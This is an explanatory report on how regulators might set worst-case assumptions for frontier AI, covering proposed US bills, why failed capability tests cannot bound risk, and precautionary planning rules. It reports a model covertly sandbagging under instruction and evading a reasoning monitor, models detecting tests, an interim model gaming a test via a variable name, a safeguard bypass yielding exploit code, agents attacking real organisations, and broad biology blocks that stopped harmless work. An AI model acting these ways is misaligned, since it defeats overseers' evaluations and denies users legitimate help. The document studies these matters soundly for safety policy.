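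After the Hugging Face break-in, lawmakers from both parties introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems it deemed capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Anthropic has proposed its own legislation, which uses the same figures of 50 deaths or $1 billion and would let the Commerce Department stop a model, according to Tom's Hardware. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell set out six principles for legislation, which the Senate Commerce Committee published. They include a role for federal testing, Roll Call reported.

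The proposal most directly relevant to worst cases, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), appeared in November. It objects that companies decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. Instead, NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would write a common scale of AI hazard levels, with safeguards for each level. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyber-attacks and loss of control. Agencies would test it against real incidents and publish it within six months. Federal examiners working inside the companies would check that each model's safeguards matched its risk.

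The framework is modeled on two existing scales that work quite differently: the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels used by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In the nuclear system, officials can start by weighing the material. Under the 1992 standard, a facility fell into Category 3 at 8.4 grams of plutonium-239 and Category 2 at 900 grams. The department calculated these thresholds from the radiation dose that people nearby could receive if some of the material escaped, so the link between the amount of material and the potential harm is based on physics.

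Nobody has an equivalent calculation for AI. A biosafety level is a closer comparison, because specialists assign it by judging how easily an organism spreads, how severe the disease is, whether treatment exists and what work the laboratory plans to do. Anthropic loosely based its safety levels on this system in 2023. But specialists usually judge a known organism with a record of infections. With an AI model, there may be no past incidents to consult, and its abilities can change when someone gives it better tools. Testing the scale against real incidents would help most with cyber-attacks and least with biological weapons.

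Six months is also a short time to agree on the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on an earlier proposal for federal rules, warned that even cyber and weapons capabilities lack agreed evaluation methods. It objected to leaving CAISI to develop those methods later with the companies it would be measuring. It also warned that Congress might displace state laws before the federal system was working.

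Congress had enacted none of these proposals by 4 December 2026. The November framework is a policy statement, not a bill, and names no sponsor. If agencies did write the scale, the United States would have its first official public account of which AI capabilities call for which safeguards. The agencies would have to decide how much harm each level represents, because the framework does not set a number of deaths or an amount of damage for any level.

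## Can a negative test result put a ceiling on the worst case?

An agency that placed a model at a low hazard level would usually be relying on tests that the model had failed. To treat those failures as a ceiling on the worst case, the agency needs an argument with at least six premises:

1. The model failed the proxy tasks often enough that bad luck does not explain it.
2. The testers drew out as much of the model's ability as anyone else could.
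3. The model will not gain the ability later, through better tools or further training.
4. The model was trying to succeed.
5. Nobody could use the model to cause the harm unless it could do the proxy tasks.
6. The testers considered every way in which the model could contribute to the harm.

If all six premises are true, planners can leave out any scenario that depends on the ability. If any premise is false, the model's failure on the tests no longer justifies leaving the scenario out, though this doesn't show that the model is dangerous. If each premise independently had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be only about 53%.

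In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) identify three assumptions behind tests of existing models: that the threat models are complete, the proxy tasks are valid and the elicitation is adequate. In a second 2024 paper, on what evaluations can and cannot do, they conclude that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capability, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out everything a model can do.

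That claim has held up well. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judged that tests could not yet rule out a given harmful capability, and the 2026 edition repeated this. OpenAI describes its test results for Astra as a lower bound on what the model might do. The main change since 2024 is that testers have measured some of the errors, so an official can see how large they are for a particular model.

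### How much can a run of failures show?

Suppose a model has the same chance of success, p, on each of n independent trials. The chance that it fails all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a run of failures that long would happen only 5% of the time:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n**

With no successes in 30 trials, the true success rate could therefore still be about 10%. This is the highest rate that the tests failed to exclude, not the most likely one. But an attacker can try more than once, and the chance of at least one success in m attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ:

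| Trials, all failed | Highest success rate not excluded | Chance of at least one success in 20 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | about 88% |
| 300 | about 1% | about 18% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | about 2% |

Testers need to run many more trials than attackers will make attempts. If the two numbers are equal, even a test in which every trial fails cannot rule out a 95% chance that at least one attack succeeds. To rule out a chance above 1% across 20 attempts, testers would need about 6,000 failures in a row. AISI made ten attempts at each of its simulated networks, and ten failures would still be consistent with a success rate as high as about 26% per attempt.

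The trials must also be independent, and often they aren't. If testers give a model ten tries at each of three tasks, and it makes the same mistake every time it sees a given task, the 30 failures provide little more evidence than three would. Three independent failures are compatible with a success rate as high as about 63%.

These figures cover only sampling error, which comes from seeing a limited number of the model's possible attempts. If a fault in the testers' software stops the model from opening the program it is supposed to attack, the model will fail all 3,000 trials and the calculated limit will be misleadingly low. The other five premises concern errors of this kind, which more trials do not reduce.

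### Did the testers draw out the full ability?

The best-known example of weak elicitation is GPT-4 Turbo's score on buffer overflows, which rose from 5% to 71% with better software. Elicitation has mattered in other tests too. According to *Frontier Lag*, METR showed in 2024 that changing the elicitation made much more difference than changing the model version on some agentic tasks.

Refusals are a common cause of misleading scores, because a model that declines to answer a question gets the same mark as one that doesn't know the answer. OpenAI corrects for this by also calculating what Astra's score would be if every refusal counted as a success. It did so for four tests of troubleshooting in biology, which it uses to judge whether a model has reached the High threshold:

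| Test | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes | Score suggesting High capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems, some with images | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Mistakes in published protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Mistakes in unpublished protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Correcting for refusals changed the verdict on only one test, the multiple-choice questions. Astra's uncorrected score was well below the experts' level, but its corrected score was above it. A developer that ignored refusals would have needed a safety margin of about 17 points to catch this.

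Counting every refusal as a success overstates the model's ability, but it does put a ceiling on how much refusals could have lowered the score. Developers can also test a version of the model that rarely refuses. OpenAI did this for some of its tests of the Critical biological threshold, and the scores hardly changed. On a test of predicting how mutations affect a protein, the standard version scored 0.40 and the version that rarely refuses scored 0.35, against a threshold of 0.60. Refusals probably didn't lower the standard version's score much on that test.

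Another of OpenAI's results shows why testers should be suspicious of very low scores. On a test of which of five proteins would bind to a target, Astra scored 0.0%, with or without refusals, although its predecessor had scored 7.6%. Each question had exactly one right answer, so naming one protein at random would have scored about 20%. OpenAI had not told the models how many proteins would bind, and Astra may have named none or several. A score below the level of guessing is poor evidence of a model's ability. OpenAI has retired the test, partly because some interim versions of the model had inferred the number of right answers from a variable name.

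Time limits can also hide an ability. Astra took 29 hours to produce its first working browser exploit, so a test that stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart suggested, without much confidence, that later models might depend less on specialised supporting software. OpenAI's browser and kernel trials fit this, since Astra succeeded with the company's standard coding agent and common research tools. If this trend continues, test results will depend less on the choice of software and more on how long testers let the model work.

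For open-weight models, the relevant version is the one users can make by removing the safeguards. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) measured the difference in dangerous capability between safeguarded and modified versions of Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5 models, and found that it grew with model size. The measurement is indirect, because it multiplies how often a model answers dangerous questions by how well it answers harmless ones. The models tested also had fairly weak safeguards. Still, the findings suggest that results for a safeguarded model become a worse guide to the modified version as models grow.

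For misuse, testers only have to outdo the attackers, but developers rarely show that they have met this standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one company half marks for a framework that listed its elicitation methods but neither justified them with evidence nor compared them with what attackers might do. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) recommends that developers publish each result as a lower bound, along with the conditions of the test. An official could then at least see whether the testers had spent two days or two months on the test.

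### Ability that arrives after the test

Users may learn to get more from an existing model by writing better supporting software, training it further or giving it better instructions. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model with only some of the skills for a dangerous task might pick up the rest from material in its prompt. Testing the skills separately could make such a model look safe.

Developers also update their models. For example, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the simulated industrial attack that the first version had failed. An official who had used the first result to exclude attacks on industrial systems from a plan would have had to add them back within weeks.

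Developers can respond by retesting regularly, which works if they can still act on what they find. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add safeguards or withdraw it. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* argues that the developer of an open-weight model should do this testing before release, because nobody can withdraw the model afterward.

Some developers go further and use tests of today's model to judge whether it is safe to train the next one. They look for precursors, which are weaker abilities that should appear before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart list seven more assumptions behind this approach, including that the dangerous ability cannot appear without the precursor, and that the two appear far enough apart for a test to take place in between. They accept that some abilities have a natural order, since a model will probably learn basic programming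 before it can hide a flaw in complicated code. For most dangerous abilities, nobody can show that such an order exists. If one improvement in training produced both abilities together, testing for the precursor would give no warning.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built an early mathematical model of how late such testing might be. They put danger on a scale from 0 to 10, with a threshold at 5, and assume that AI becomes more dangerous by one unit in each time step. At each level of danger, the tests have a sensitivity, r, which is the rate at which they detect that level. The chance of never noticing that AI has crossed the threshold depends on the total sensitivity above it:

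**Chance of missing the crossing = e^−(r × width of the range above the threshold)**

If r varies, we add the products for each part of the range. Setting r to 2 or 0.5 reproduces the paper's two cases. If r is 0.5 from level 5 to level 10, the chance of a miss is e^−2.5, or about 8%. Bova and colleagues then suppose that testers lack the resources to build hard tests, so r falls to 0.1 above level 6. The chance of a miss rises to e^−(0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4), or about 41%.

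| Testing above the threshold | Stronger tests (r = 2) | Weaker tests (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Equally sensitive up to level 10 | Almost no misses, average lag 0.5 steps | About 8% missed, average lag 1.5 steps |
| Very little above level 6 | About 10% missed, average lag just under 0.5 steps | About 40% missed, average lag 1.27 steps |

When testing is cut back, the average lag in the weaker case falls from 1.5 steps to 1.27, but this is not an improvement because the average leaves out the crossings that testers miss. If the threshold lies above the level where testing is cut back, the chance that testers miss the crossing rises above 80% in both cases.

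The inputs are illustrative, so the results don't estimate how late real testers will be. The model also leaves out false alarms and puts all dangers on a single scale. It is still useful for showing why tests should extend well beyond the threshold. Tests just below the dangerous level give early warning, but a developer shouldn't put all its effort into them, because if they miss the change, only harder tests can catch it later. In 2026, developers are retiring tests because the best models get nearly full marks, so they have to keep building harder ones just to prevent sensitivity from falling.

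### Was the model trying?

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a philosophical definition on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". It also distinguishes competence (having the capability) from performance (showing it). A ceiling on the worst case is a claim about competence, but a test measures performance. This distinction hardly mattered for most of the history of software testing, because programs could not detect that they were being tested.

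Models can now often tell when they are being tested. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, examined Astra before its release. OpenAI reports that in 41.1% of Apollo's samples, Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it was being tested, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At the highest effort, the figure for Astra was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

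More realistic tests make models less likely to notice that they are being tested, but some still do. When OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 real coding tasks from its own staff, Astra showed awareness that it was being tested in 9.6% of them. This figure includes only the cases where the model wrote down its suspicion, so the true rate could be higher.

Apollo and OpenAI were testing behaviour, not dangerous capabilities, and a model that recognises a test may still do its best. But it might also underperform on purpose, and a ceiling based on its score could then be too low. To check whether Astra could do this undetected, OpenAI told it to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had failed on purpose. The same monitor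 caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate failures. OpenAI concluded that it would probably not reliably detect covert underperformance if Astra attempted it.

This experiment measured what Astra can do when instructed, and it is not evidence that Astra has ever underperformed on its own initiative. But a negative result can put a ceiling on the worst case only if there is positive evidence that the model was trying. A developer could have offered the monitor's record as such evidence for Sol, but that record provides little support for Astra.

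One possible remedy is to train the model further on the task, since a model that has learned to do a task well may be less able to underperform deliberately. Barnett and Thiergart think this might work where people can supply examples of good performance, such as known software flaws. The training can't reveal an ability that no human has, because nobody can write the examples.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* suggests a different remedy, a more discerning evaluator. Its theory implies that such an evaluator might expose a concealed ability, whereas pushing the same model harder will not if the original evaluator cannot perceive the difference. The theory also predicts that adding random noise to a concealing model's weights should make the model return to its unconcealed answers. The paper leaves both predictions for others to test, so neither method is established.

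How much a hidden ability matters depends on the scenario. If a model hid an ability from everyone, criminals could not use it either, so the ceiling on misuse would still hold. That ceiling could fail if the model held back only when it recognised a test. For sabotage, the hidden ability is itself the danger, so an inability argument like Google DeepMind's is especially vulnerable to this objection.

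### Do the proxy tasks cover the real obstacle?

A proxy task can support a ceiling only if success at it is necessary for the harm. Barnett and Thiergart point out that the argument for a ceiling fails if there is another route to the same result. Many tests are not designed to meet this demanding condition. A test that a dangerous model would probably pass is useful as a warning, but a dangerous model might still fail it.

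OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology because three of its four troubleshooting scores were above the level that suggests High capability. On the fourth test, which covers mistakes in published protocols, Astra scored below that level even with every refusal counted as a success. A developer that had run only that test could have set its worst case below the one OpenAI now plans for.

OpenAI's case that Astra is not Critical in biology rests on four tests, three of them new, and Astra scored below the threshold on all four. One of the new tests used unpublished laboratory data on whether certain bat coronaviruses could enter the cells of various mammals. Astra scored 0.42 and a version of it without refusals scored 0.45, compared with a threshold of 0.75. OpenAI acknowledges that this task is less directly relevant to a threat than the design problem it stands in for.

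OpenAI gives a better reason for relying on the protein test. Predicting the effects of single mutations, with about half the results already supplied, is more constrained than designing something new, so a model that can't do the easier task probably can't do the harder one. This is a sensible reason to treat success on the easier task as necessary for the harder one, but it assumes that both draw on the same skill. The thresholds are also uncertain. OpenAI set them after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and says this was difficult.

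*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes two ways to make such arguments. A bottleneck assessment tests whether a model can remove an obstacle that experts think stops attackers. In a threat simulation, people or models work through a safe version of a large part of the attack. This method doesn't rely on experts having picked the right obstacle.

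Realistic simulations are expensive, so testers can run only a few. The laboratory trial with novices was one of the largest ever, yet it could not rule out that AI doubled the success rate. Automated questions are cheap enough to ask in the numbers needed for a precise result, but they may measure a skill that attackers don't need. An official who wants a ceiling therefore has to use both kinds of test and check whether their results agree.

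### Threat models that nobody wrote down

The last premise is the hardest to check, because testers cannot list what they have not thought of. Barnett and Thiergart think it may be justifiable for misuse, if testers can find every route that attackers could. They are much more pessimistic about AI systems acting on their own, which might notice routes that no human would. The incidents of summer 2026 support their pessimism, because the main threat models for sabotage had not covered agents that attack real organisations to finish an exercise.

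Consulting more people helps. OpenAI held a two-day workshop with 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders while preparing for models that might reach the Critical biological threshold. It reports that the participants helped identify the main obstacles an attacker would face and choose tests for them. Independent testers can also bring different ideas about where a model might be dangerous, and they have less reason to want a reassuring result.

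But outside testers usually have less time and access than the developer, which makes their negative results weaker. Apollo had three days with Astra. AISI did not have time to complete its planned tests of whether the model could evade monitoring while working as an agent. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and if that had been the only published result, it would have looked like a reason to exclude the attacks that OpenAI saw from the worst case. An independent test can show that a developer has missed something, but a short test that finds nothing adds little to the developer's own negative result.

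### When does a thorough search count?

None of these replies proves that an ability is absent, but HSE does not require proof. It makes allowance for a persistent lack of evidence after a thorough search. The UK government's *Principles of managing risks to the public* are similar, but add that a lack of evidence alone will not establish that a threat is absent or that it is present, so an official should not treat every gap in testing as a sign of hidden danger.

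The word "persistent" is hard to apply to AI. A suspected carcinogen is the same substance after ten years of research, so studies of it accumulate. A leading AI model may have a successor within months, and years of reassuring results from earlier models are little evidence that the successor lacks a new ability.

Some evidence about an older model's safety carries over to weaker new models. The Frontier Model Forum describes relative assessments, which compare a new model with an older one that its developer has already judged safe to release. If the new model scores consistently lower on relevant tests, and the older one has been in wide use for two years without contributing to serious harm, the official has much more than a few weeks of laboratory results, because millions of users have in effect been searching the older model for dangerous abilities. Some successful misuse may go unreported,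 and special training in one field could make the comparison unreliable for a small model. But this is probably the strongest argument for a ceiling, and it applies to most of the models that companies release, though not to one that is more capable than any before it.

For the most capable models, a ceiling might still be possible if it is narrow. Suppose a developer wants to rule out an untrained person making a biological weapon with an ordinary account. Its testers could use a version of the model without refusals, work for longer than such a person would, and simulate the main stages of making the weapon. They could repeat the tests whenever the model or its tools changed, and outside teams with enough time could try to disprove the results. If every team kept failing by a wide margin, HSE's allowance would reasonably apply. The same results would not justify ruling out a trained biologist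 or a state programme, and they would no longer apply if someone stole the weights.

Testers have no comparable method for a capable model acting on its own. There are no human attackers to outperform, so Barnett and Thiergart argue that testers would have to get close to the limit of what the model can do. If the model might also be holding back, testers can't find out how close they are by putting in more effort of the same kind.

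Barnett and Thiergart therefore propose that regulators require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their tests, and halt development if the justification is inadequate. They say developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions, so a regulator who applied the rule strictly would probably have to stop work on the most capable models now. Publishing the assumptions is worthwhile even if development isn't halted, because it lets outside experts find the weakest one.

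HSE's method gives the regulator an alternative to a halt when the argument for a ceiling fails. The regulator can keep the scenario in the plan and require safeguards that would be adequate if it happened. OpenAI did this when it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. If no available safeguard would be adequate, the regulator faces the choice that Barnett and Thiergart describe.

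## How far beyond the test results should a precautionary assumption go?

A regulator can keep a scenario in the plan when tests fail to exclude it. But tests fail to exclude a great many scenarios, and someone has to choose among them. There are three main rules for choosing:

- Under a measured-harms rule, officials plan only for harms that test results support.
- Under a causal-account rule, they plan for any serious harm with a sound explanation of how it could happen, whether or not anyone has measured the ability behind it.
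- Under a ratchet rule, a test result can raise the assumed worst case, but only stronger evidence can lower it.

### The case for planning only for measured harms

Worst-case assumptions have no natural stopping point. Suppose a safeguard costs C a year and would prevent a fraction e of a possible disaster that costs L. The safeguard is worth having if the yearly chance of the disaster is above a break-even level:

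**Break-even probability = C ÷ (e × L)**

In an invented example, a safeguard costs $1 billion a year and would prevent half the damage from a $1 trillion disaster. It is worthwhile if the chance of the disaster is above 0.2% a year. If the planner assumes a disaster a thousand times worse, the break-even chance falls to two in a million a year. Nobody can show that the real chance is lower than that, so an official who can assume ever larger disasters can justify any restriction. Requiring a test result limits which disasters officials may assume, but not how large they assume each one to be.

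The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* describes a study of where to allow wind farms in Germany's Black Forest, home to a threatened population of large grouse. The study acknowledges that planning for the worst case can lead to "exaggeration of the real risk", so its precautions were graded and temporary. The strictest limits applied around the birds' most important habitats, and planners were to revise the limits as knowledge improved.

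Excessive precaution can also create new dangers. HSE gives the example of a ban on one solvent that leads firms to use a more hazardous one. Japan shut down most of its nuclear plants after the Fukushima disaster. Critics quoted by the OECD say the country then imported fossil fuels, which raised energy prices and greenhouse gas emissions.

The US export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 show how much disruption a hasty restriction on AI can cause. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the order followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, found several software flaws and obtained code to exploit one of them, whereas Zafar's report traced the controls to a supply-chain dispute. Anthropic had to exclude foreign nationals at once and could not check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Most users could not use Fable 5 for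 almost three weeks.

Anthropic then found that every model it tested could produce the same exploit code, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If that finding is right, the suspension gave very little protection against that code. Officials may reasonably have feared that the same trick would give access to more dangerous abilities, but a measured-harms rule would have required them to check this first.

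The case of "mad cow disease" is a strong argument against the rule. According to the OECD, British officials recognised a possible risk to human health as soon as vets diagnosed the first cases, but the government took no regulatory action at first and kept information from the public. It set up a small expert committee only in 1988, by which time people had eaten a lot of infected meat. The disease later proved fatal in humans. Officials who waited for a measured harm would have made the same mistake.

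### What HSE's conditions would admit

A rule that admits only measured capabilities is narrower than HSE's policy, which also accepts a "plausible causal hypothesis", so a regulator that followed that policy could not adopt it. But HSE's second condition, that the harm is too uncertain for an ordinary risk assessment, excludes some harms that AI makes worse. Applied to five AI harms, the two conditions would probably work out like this:

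| Harm | Good reason to believe it might occur | Too uncertain for ordinary assessment | Precautionary scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| More phishing and email fraud | Yes, from crime records | Probably not, since the records allow a rough estimate | No |
| A novice makes a known biological weapon | Yes, from tests and a causal account | Yes | Yes |
| A rogue model survives determined efforts to remove it | Yes, from a causal account and partial test results | Yes | Yes |
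| AI persuades people to act against their own interests on a huge scale | Perhaps, from a disputed causal account | Yes | Only if the account survives expert criticism |
| A novice builds a nuclear weapon with a chatbot's help | No, because the account does not explain where the fissile material comes from | Does not arise | No |

Causal hypotheses about AI are easy to produce, especially with a language model, so they need screening. HSE's wording helps by requiring that the theory be sound and face peer review where necessary. For AI, officials could require an account to set out each step of the harm, what stops people at the hardest step today, and how the model would remove that obstacle. The account should also state what observation would count against it.

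The nuclear scenario fails this filter. The scenario in which a trained biologist uses a model to make a known agent passes it, but a rule that covers only measured harms would leave that scenario out of the plan because nobody has run the right experiment. OpenAI's five criteria for tracking a risk would be much closer to HSE's policy without the requirement that the risk be measurable.

### MIRI's critique

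Filtering hypotheses doesn't help with harms that nobody has thought of. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, a 2025 essay by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, argues that developers' frameworks largely ignore such harms. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, published it in a series that presents authors' own views. The essay compares developing advanced AI to crossing a minefield, where people need to avoid the mines they can detect, get better at detecting mines, and avoid the ones they still can't detect. Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five frameworks and found some effort at the first task, less at the second and almost none at the third.

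Collman and colleagues give persuasion as one example. Anthropic's 2025 policy left it out because the company did not yet understand it well enough, although the same policy promised a compelling case that no unexamined threat posed a substantial risk. They object that a lack of understanding does not justify leaving persuasion out the way evidence of a low risk would.

They also think companies treat test results as more certain than they are. Google DeepMind's framework, for instance, says that models "pose risks" when it should say that the company *assesses* them to pose risks. The frameworks made little or no allowance for tests that miss a dangerous ability.

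Two of their arguments affect which scenario to choose. Abilities tend to improve together, so a model that crosses a threshold on the company's list may also have crossed others that nobody listed. A strong result in cyber-offence would then be some reason to assume greater ability in biology too. There may also be several routes to the same harm. Collman and colleagues suggest that practical knowledge of biology, a general talent for learning new skills, or very good planning and delegation could each be enough to engineer a pathogen.

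They want each company to estimate the total risk it creates, including the risk from unknown sources, and to stop if that risk exceeds the expected benefit. The company should publish numbers, even if they are guesses, for the chance that its tests miss a dangerous ability, the chance that its safeguards fail, and the risk it will accept.

The incidents of summer 2026 support Collman and colleagues' diagnosis, and developers have responded to part of it. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argues that severe misalignment it has not detected is "very unlikely", and that its threat modelling is sufficient. These claims address the right question, but without the numbers that Collman and colleagues asked for.

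Numerical estimates of the risk would make it easier to see how much people disagree, but would not resolve the disagreement. Collman and colleagues believe an extinction-level disaster is very likely, while a developer would presumably give a much lower estimate, and there is no record of past disasters to check either one against. An official who used either number to set a worst case would be adopting someone's general view of AI.

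Safeguards that don't depend on a particular scenario are a more practical protection against unlisted harms. HSE applies this idea to nuclear plants, which need several independent barriers so that one unforeseen failure does not become a disaster. For AI, comparable measures include isolated test environments, complete logs and the ability to withdraw a model quickly. These measures would have limited the damage last summer even if nobody had predicted the incidents.

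### How far up, and what brings it down

Toxicology offers one way to decide how far an assumption should go beyond a measurement. When HSE assesses toxic substances, it adds safety factors whose size depends on how good the data are, how severe the effect is, and whether scientists are extrapolating to people from animals or test tubes. Proxy tasks for AI also require extrapolation, much as animal studies do. An official could go only slightly beyond the results of a trial in which an AI model attacked real, current software, but much further beyond those of a multiple-choice virology test.

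In 2001, HSE also had two kinds of limit for exposure to airborne chemicals. If scientists could identify a level with minimal risk, HSE set the limit there. If they couldn't, as with many substances that cause cancer or asthma, HSE based the limit on what good practice could achieve and at what cost. Nobody can yet identify a safe level of biological ability in an AI model, so the second method fits better. It lets decision-makers consider the cost of safeguards without understating the danger.

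The ratchet rule follows this logic, but if no realistic evidence can lower the assumption, restrictions will only accumulate, and the rule becomes the causal-account rule with a delay. Dutch government guidelines, which the OECD summarises, address this by allowing officials to scale down precautionary measures if objective research shows that the danger is less than they expected. An AI regulator could state at the start what research would count, such as a laboratory trial with trained biologists that was large enough to rule out a worrying effect.

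### Other ways to find the scenario

Past incidents show who tries to cause harm, which a capability test can't measure. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could have supported biological weapons, including a study of how H5N1 bird flu adapts to mammals. Incidents also draw attention to ordinary methods. Breaking Defense (2026) published an argument that AI companies should take conventional terrorist attacks about as seriously as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. Terrorists have usually preferred cheap and reliable weapons, and tests that concentrate on exotic ones can miss this.

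But incident records contain only what someone noticed. HSE also warns that a small sample can mislead and that a long record may include accidents that developed quite differently. It tells analysts to question whether old rates still apply when technology has changed. The three problems HSE describes are all severe for AI and biology.

When there are no incidents, analogy with a known hazard can supply a scenario. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case used the CrowdStrike failure this way and found a route to severe harm that needed no expert stealth. But the result depends heavily on the hazard chosen. In *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, Cremieux objects to Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's comparison of advanced AI to nuclear weapons, while conceding that Amodei did not ask for export controls on strong models. Strict controls will seem more natural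 to an official who accepts the nuclear comparison than to one who thinks of AI as ordinary software. HSE asks for similarity to something known to be dangerous, so the official should have to say which feature the two hazards share.

Structured expert judgement can cover harms for which no test exists. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) consulted 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants answer questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. Its category of dangerous capabilities includes political strategy and manipulation as well as weapons and cyber-offence, and it describes these as low-probability, high-impact risks. One participant pointed to poor coordination between AI developers and the organisations that run their models, a danger that no test of a model would reveal.

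Experts can still share a mistake, and the studies they rely on conflict. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) contrasts a 2025 RAND paper, which found that AI models increase the risk of biological weapons, with a 2024 study that found no significant improvement in attack planning. The studies used different methods and measured different outcomes, so an expert could sensibly cite either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends finding out whether experts disagree about facts, theories or values. The distinction matters when setting a worst-case assumption because better tests can resolve only disagreements about facts.

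Planners can extrapolate trends to estimate what future models will be able to do. *AI and biological risk* forecast that AI would be able to help novices acquire and deploy biological weapons by late 2025. Anthropic could not rule out a similar ability in May 2025, and by June 2026 it treated Mythos 5 as able to help with known weapons. The forecast was useful for planning, though nobody has shown that novices can complete a whole attack. Extrapolation can also underestimate capabilities, as it did when Mythos Preview scored far above AISI's projection for cyber tasks.

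Written scenarios can include human error. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published at Harvard in October 2026, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It sets out two hypothetical attacks and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major one may occur. Events could prove the predictions wrong, which gives the scenarios more weight, but nobody can fully score them until such an attack has happened.

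Officials need signs that appear earlier. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) recalls a 2023 alert that H5N1 had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief the president immediately. Panjabi advised waiting, because officials had already agreed that the trigger would be sustained spread between people, and hospital data showed no unexpected rise in cases.

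Panjabi proposes three triggers for AI and biology, each paired with an action:

| Observation | Action |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced expertise uses AI to solve laboratory problems that used to need an expert | Independent testing of models before release |
| Someone orders a dangerous AI-generated sequence from a DNA supplier, or runs it through an automated laboratory | Watermarking and tracing of biological design tools |
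| AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires | Wider screening by DNA suppliers, remote laboratories and makers of DNA synthesisers |

These triggers concern the step from written advice to physical work, where the biological tests are weakest. But some of the actions tied to them are needed to make the observations in the first place. Nobody will notice an AI-generated sequence in an order unless suppliers can already trace and screen it, so tracing and screening have to come before the trigger.

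### One model under three rules

Mythos 5 and Fable 5, released in June 2026, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The three rules would respond very differently to Anthropic's uncertain judgement that this model fell short of CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. The safeguards below are illustrations of each rule:

| Rule | Assumed worst case | Safeguards | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
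| Measured harms | A person with basic training makes a known weapon, and a well-funded team works faster | Block weapons work and the riskiest virology, but allow most drug design | Little lost research, but weak protection if the CB-2 decision is wrong |
| Causal account | A team makes a novel pathogen at least as harmful as COVID-19 | Block all research with both peaceful and harmful uses, even for most vetted scientists | Drug and vaccine researchers lose access, with no test that would restore it |
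| Ratchet | The same novel pathogen, until stronger evidence excludes it | Start with broad blocks, then narrow them and admit vetted scientists as evidence and safeguards improve | High at first, then dependent on how fast the evidence arrives |

Anthropic's approach was closest to the ratchet rule. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. When a classifier detected one, the system passed it to Claude Opus 5, a less capable model. Anthropic accepted many false alarms because misuse could be catastrophic. It says the alternative was to delay the whole release by weeks or months, so the broad block gave people outside biology earlier access.

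In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier and cut these interventions by about 85%, without deciding that the model was less dangerous. The new classifier was better at distinguishing harmless questions from risky ones, and Anthropic reports that it still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, meaning those with both peaceful and dangerous uses. If that is right, most of the earlier interventions had protected nobody. In September, Anthropic found that the next version, Mythos 5.1, also fell short of CB-2, but it was still somewhat uncertain, so it kept its precautionary assumption and the same biological safeguards.

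The burden of a severe assumption can shrink over time, because it depends on how precisely a safeguard can pick out dangerous work. Developers can improve that precision without determining how dangerous the model is.

### What over-caution has cost

The broad block stopped people from asking about symptoms and laboratory results. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that some harmless requests ended sessions mid-task. Even after the August change, Fable 5 blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic said the model was not yet usable for professional biology or drug development. These fields are hard to separate from weapons work. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists must grow the pathogen it protects against.

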